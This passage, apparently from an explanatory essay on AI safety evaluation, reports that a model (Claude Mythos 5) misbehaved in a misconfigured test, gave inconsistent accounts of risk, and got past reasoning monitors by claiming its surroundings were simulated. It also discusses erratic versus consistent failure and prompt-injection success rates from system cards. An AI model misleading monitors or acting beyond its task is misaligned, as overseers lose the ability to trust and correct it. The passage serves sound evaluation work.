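This method is also limited because the restarted runs begin with a record of what the model has already done, which may make it more likely to carry on in the same way. Anthropic found some evidence for this when it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A safety test that always puts the rule at the end would therefore overestimate how well the model follows it during long tasks.

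Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when researchers asked it to explain itself. They paused its transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers, but later in the run the figure fell to nearly zero. In another comparison, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. An investigator who asked only once could have concluded either that the model recognized the risk or that it did not.

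Automated monitors can fail as well. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and they caught the other incidents but missed the one with Claude Mythos 5. They accepted the model's repeated claim that everything around it was simulated. Running the same monitors again might not help, because they would read the same misleading reasoning. Separate monitors that can block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

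### Erratic failure and consistent failure

Suppose two models each misbehave once in 100,000 runs. One is erratic and misbehaves at random on any task, while the other is consistent and misbehaves every time on one rare kind of task. A test of 1,000 varied tasks will probably miss the misbehavior in both.

Consistent misconduct, like other systematic failures, is easier to manage once people have found it, and developers can check whether a fix worked. With the erratic model, 1,000 clean runs after a fix would be weak evidence that it had worked, because the unfixed model could easily produce them too.

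On the other hand, erratic failures are easier to contain, because comparing runs filters out random errors but not systematic ones. If a risky action requires two independent runs to agree, the erratic model will misbehave in both only about once in ten billion tasks. But if a company uses a thousand copies of the consistent model for the kind of task that triggers its failure, they will all misbehave at once.

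Consistent misconduct may also mean that a model is pursuing a harmful aim, which it could advance over many steps. The *Hot Mess* study found that errors become more random as models reason for longer, which is somewhat reassuring because an erratic model is less likely to keep to a harmful plan. But some damage takes only one step, and accidentally deleting a hospital's records does as much harm as deleting them on purpose.

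Consistent failure is therefore usually worse until someone discovers it and easier to manage afterwards. Claude Mythos 5 fits this pattern. Its tendency to misbehave in a misconfigured test went unnoticed before release, but after learning of it, Anthropic could build a test that triggers the behaviour and measure whether newer models do better.

### Chance and attack

Overseers who measure a model's failure rate in ordinary use learn little about what a determined attacker can achieve. Suppose one in every million prompts from ordinary users always makes the model give a harmful answer. The measured failure rate will be one in a million, but an attacker who finds such a prompt will succeed every time and can share it with others.

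Developers therefore test some attacks separately. One important kind is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Some developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, include the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This is pass@k from the attacker's point of view, so a high value means a low floor for the defender. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the success rates grow with k as follows.

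| One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |

A success rate of 1% may sound low, but an attacker who can send a hundred emails will probably get through.

Actual rates usually grow more slowly, because some targets are much harder than others. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the formula, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6%, so the model must have resisted every attempt in about a fifth of cases. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, and no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment. Since 78.6% and 57.1% match 11/14 and 8/14, they may come from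 a small number of scenarios.

Newer models do much better. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives success rates within 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes, again without extra safeguards. The last column below gives the range of rates within 100 attempts that would be consistent with these results.

| Model | Measured rate within 15 attempts | Possible rate within 100 attempts |
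|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 83% to nearly 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.1% | 7% to 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.0% | 1% to 6.5% |

The lower end of each range assumes that no target falls after the first 15 attempts, and the upper end assumes that all targets are equally vulnerable. Both assume that the attacker keeps making the same kinds of attempts, but an attacker who learns from failures could do better.

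The rates also differ widely between uses, which the overall figures don't show. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the rate within 15 attempts was 0.2% in coding, 4.0% when the model used software tools, and 24.4% when it operated a computer through its screen. A company that uses the model only for coding can expect much less trouble from such attacks than one that lets it operate a computer.

The choice of attacker matters just as much. In another test, Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models, with 200 attempts at each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be at most about 1.5%, far below the model's 24.4% for computer use on the other benchmark. The scenarios differed, and an attacker trained against older models may have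 learned weaknesses that the newer one no longer has, so its low success rate is not an upper limit for other attackers.
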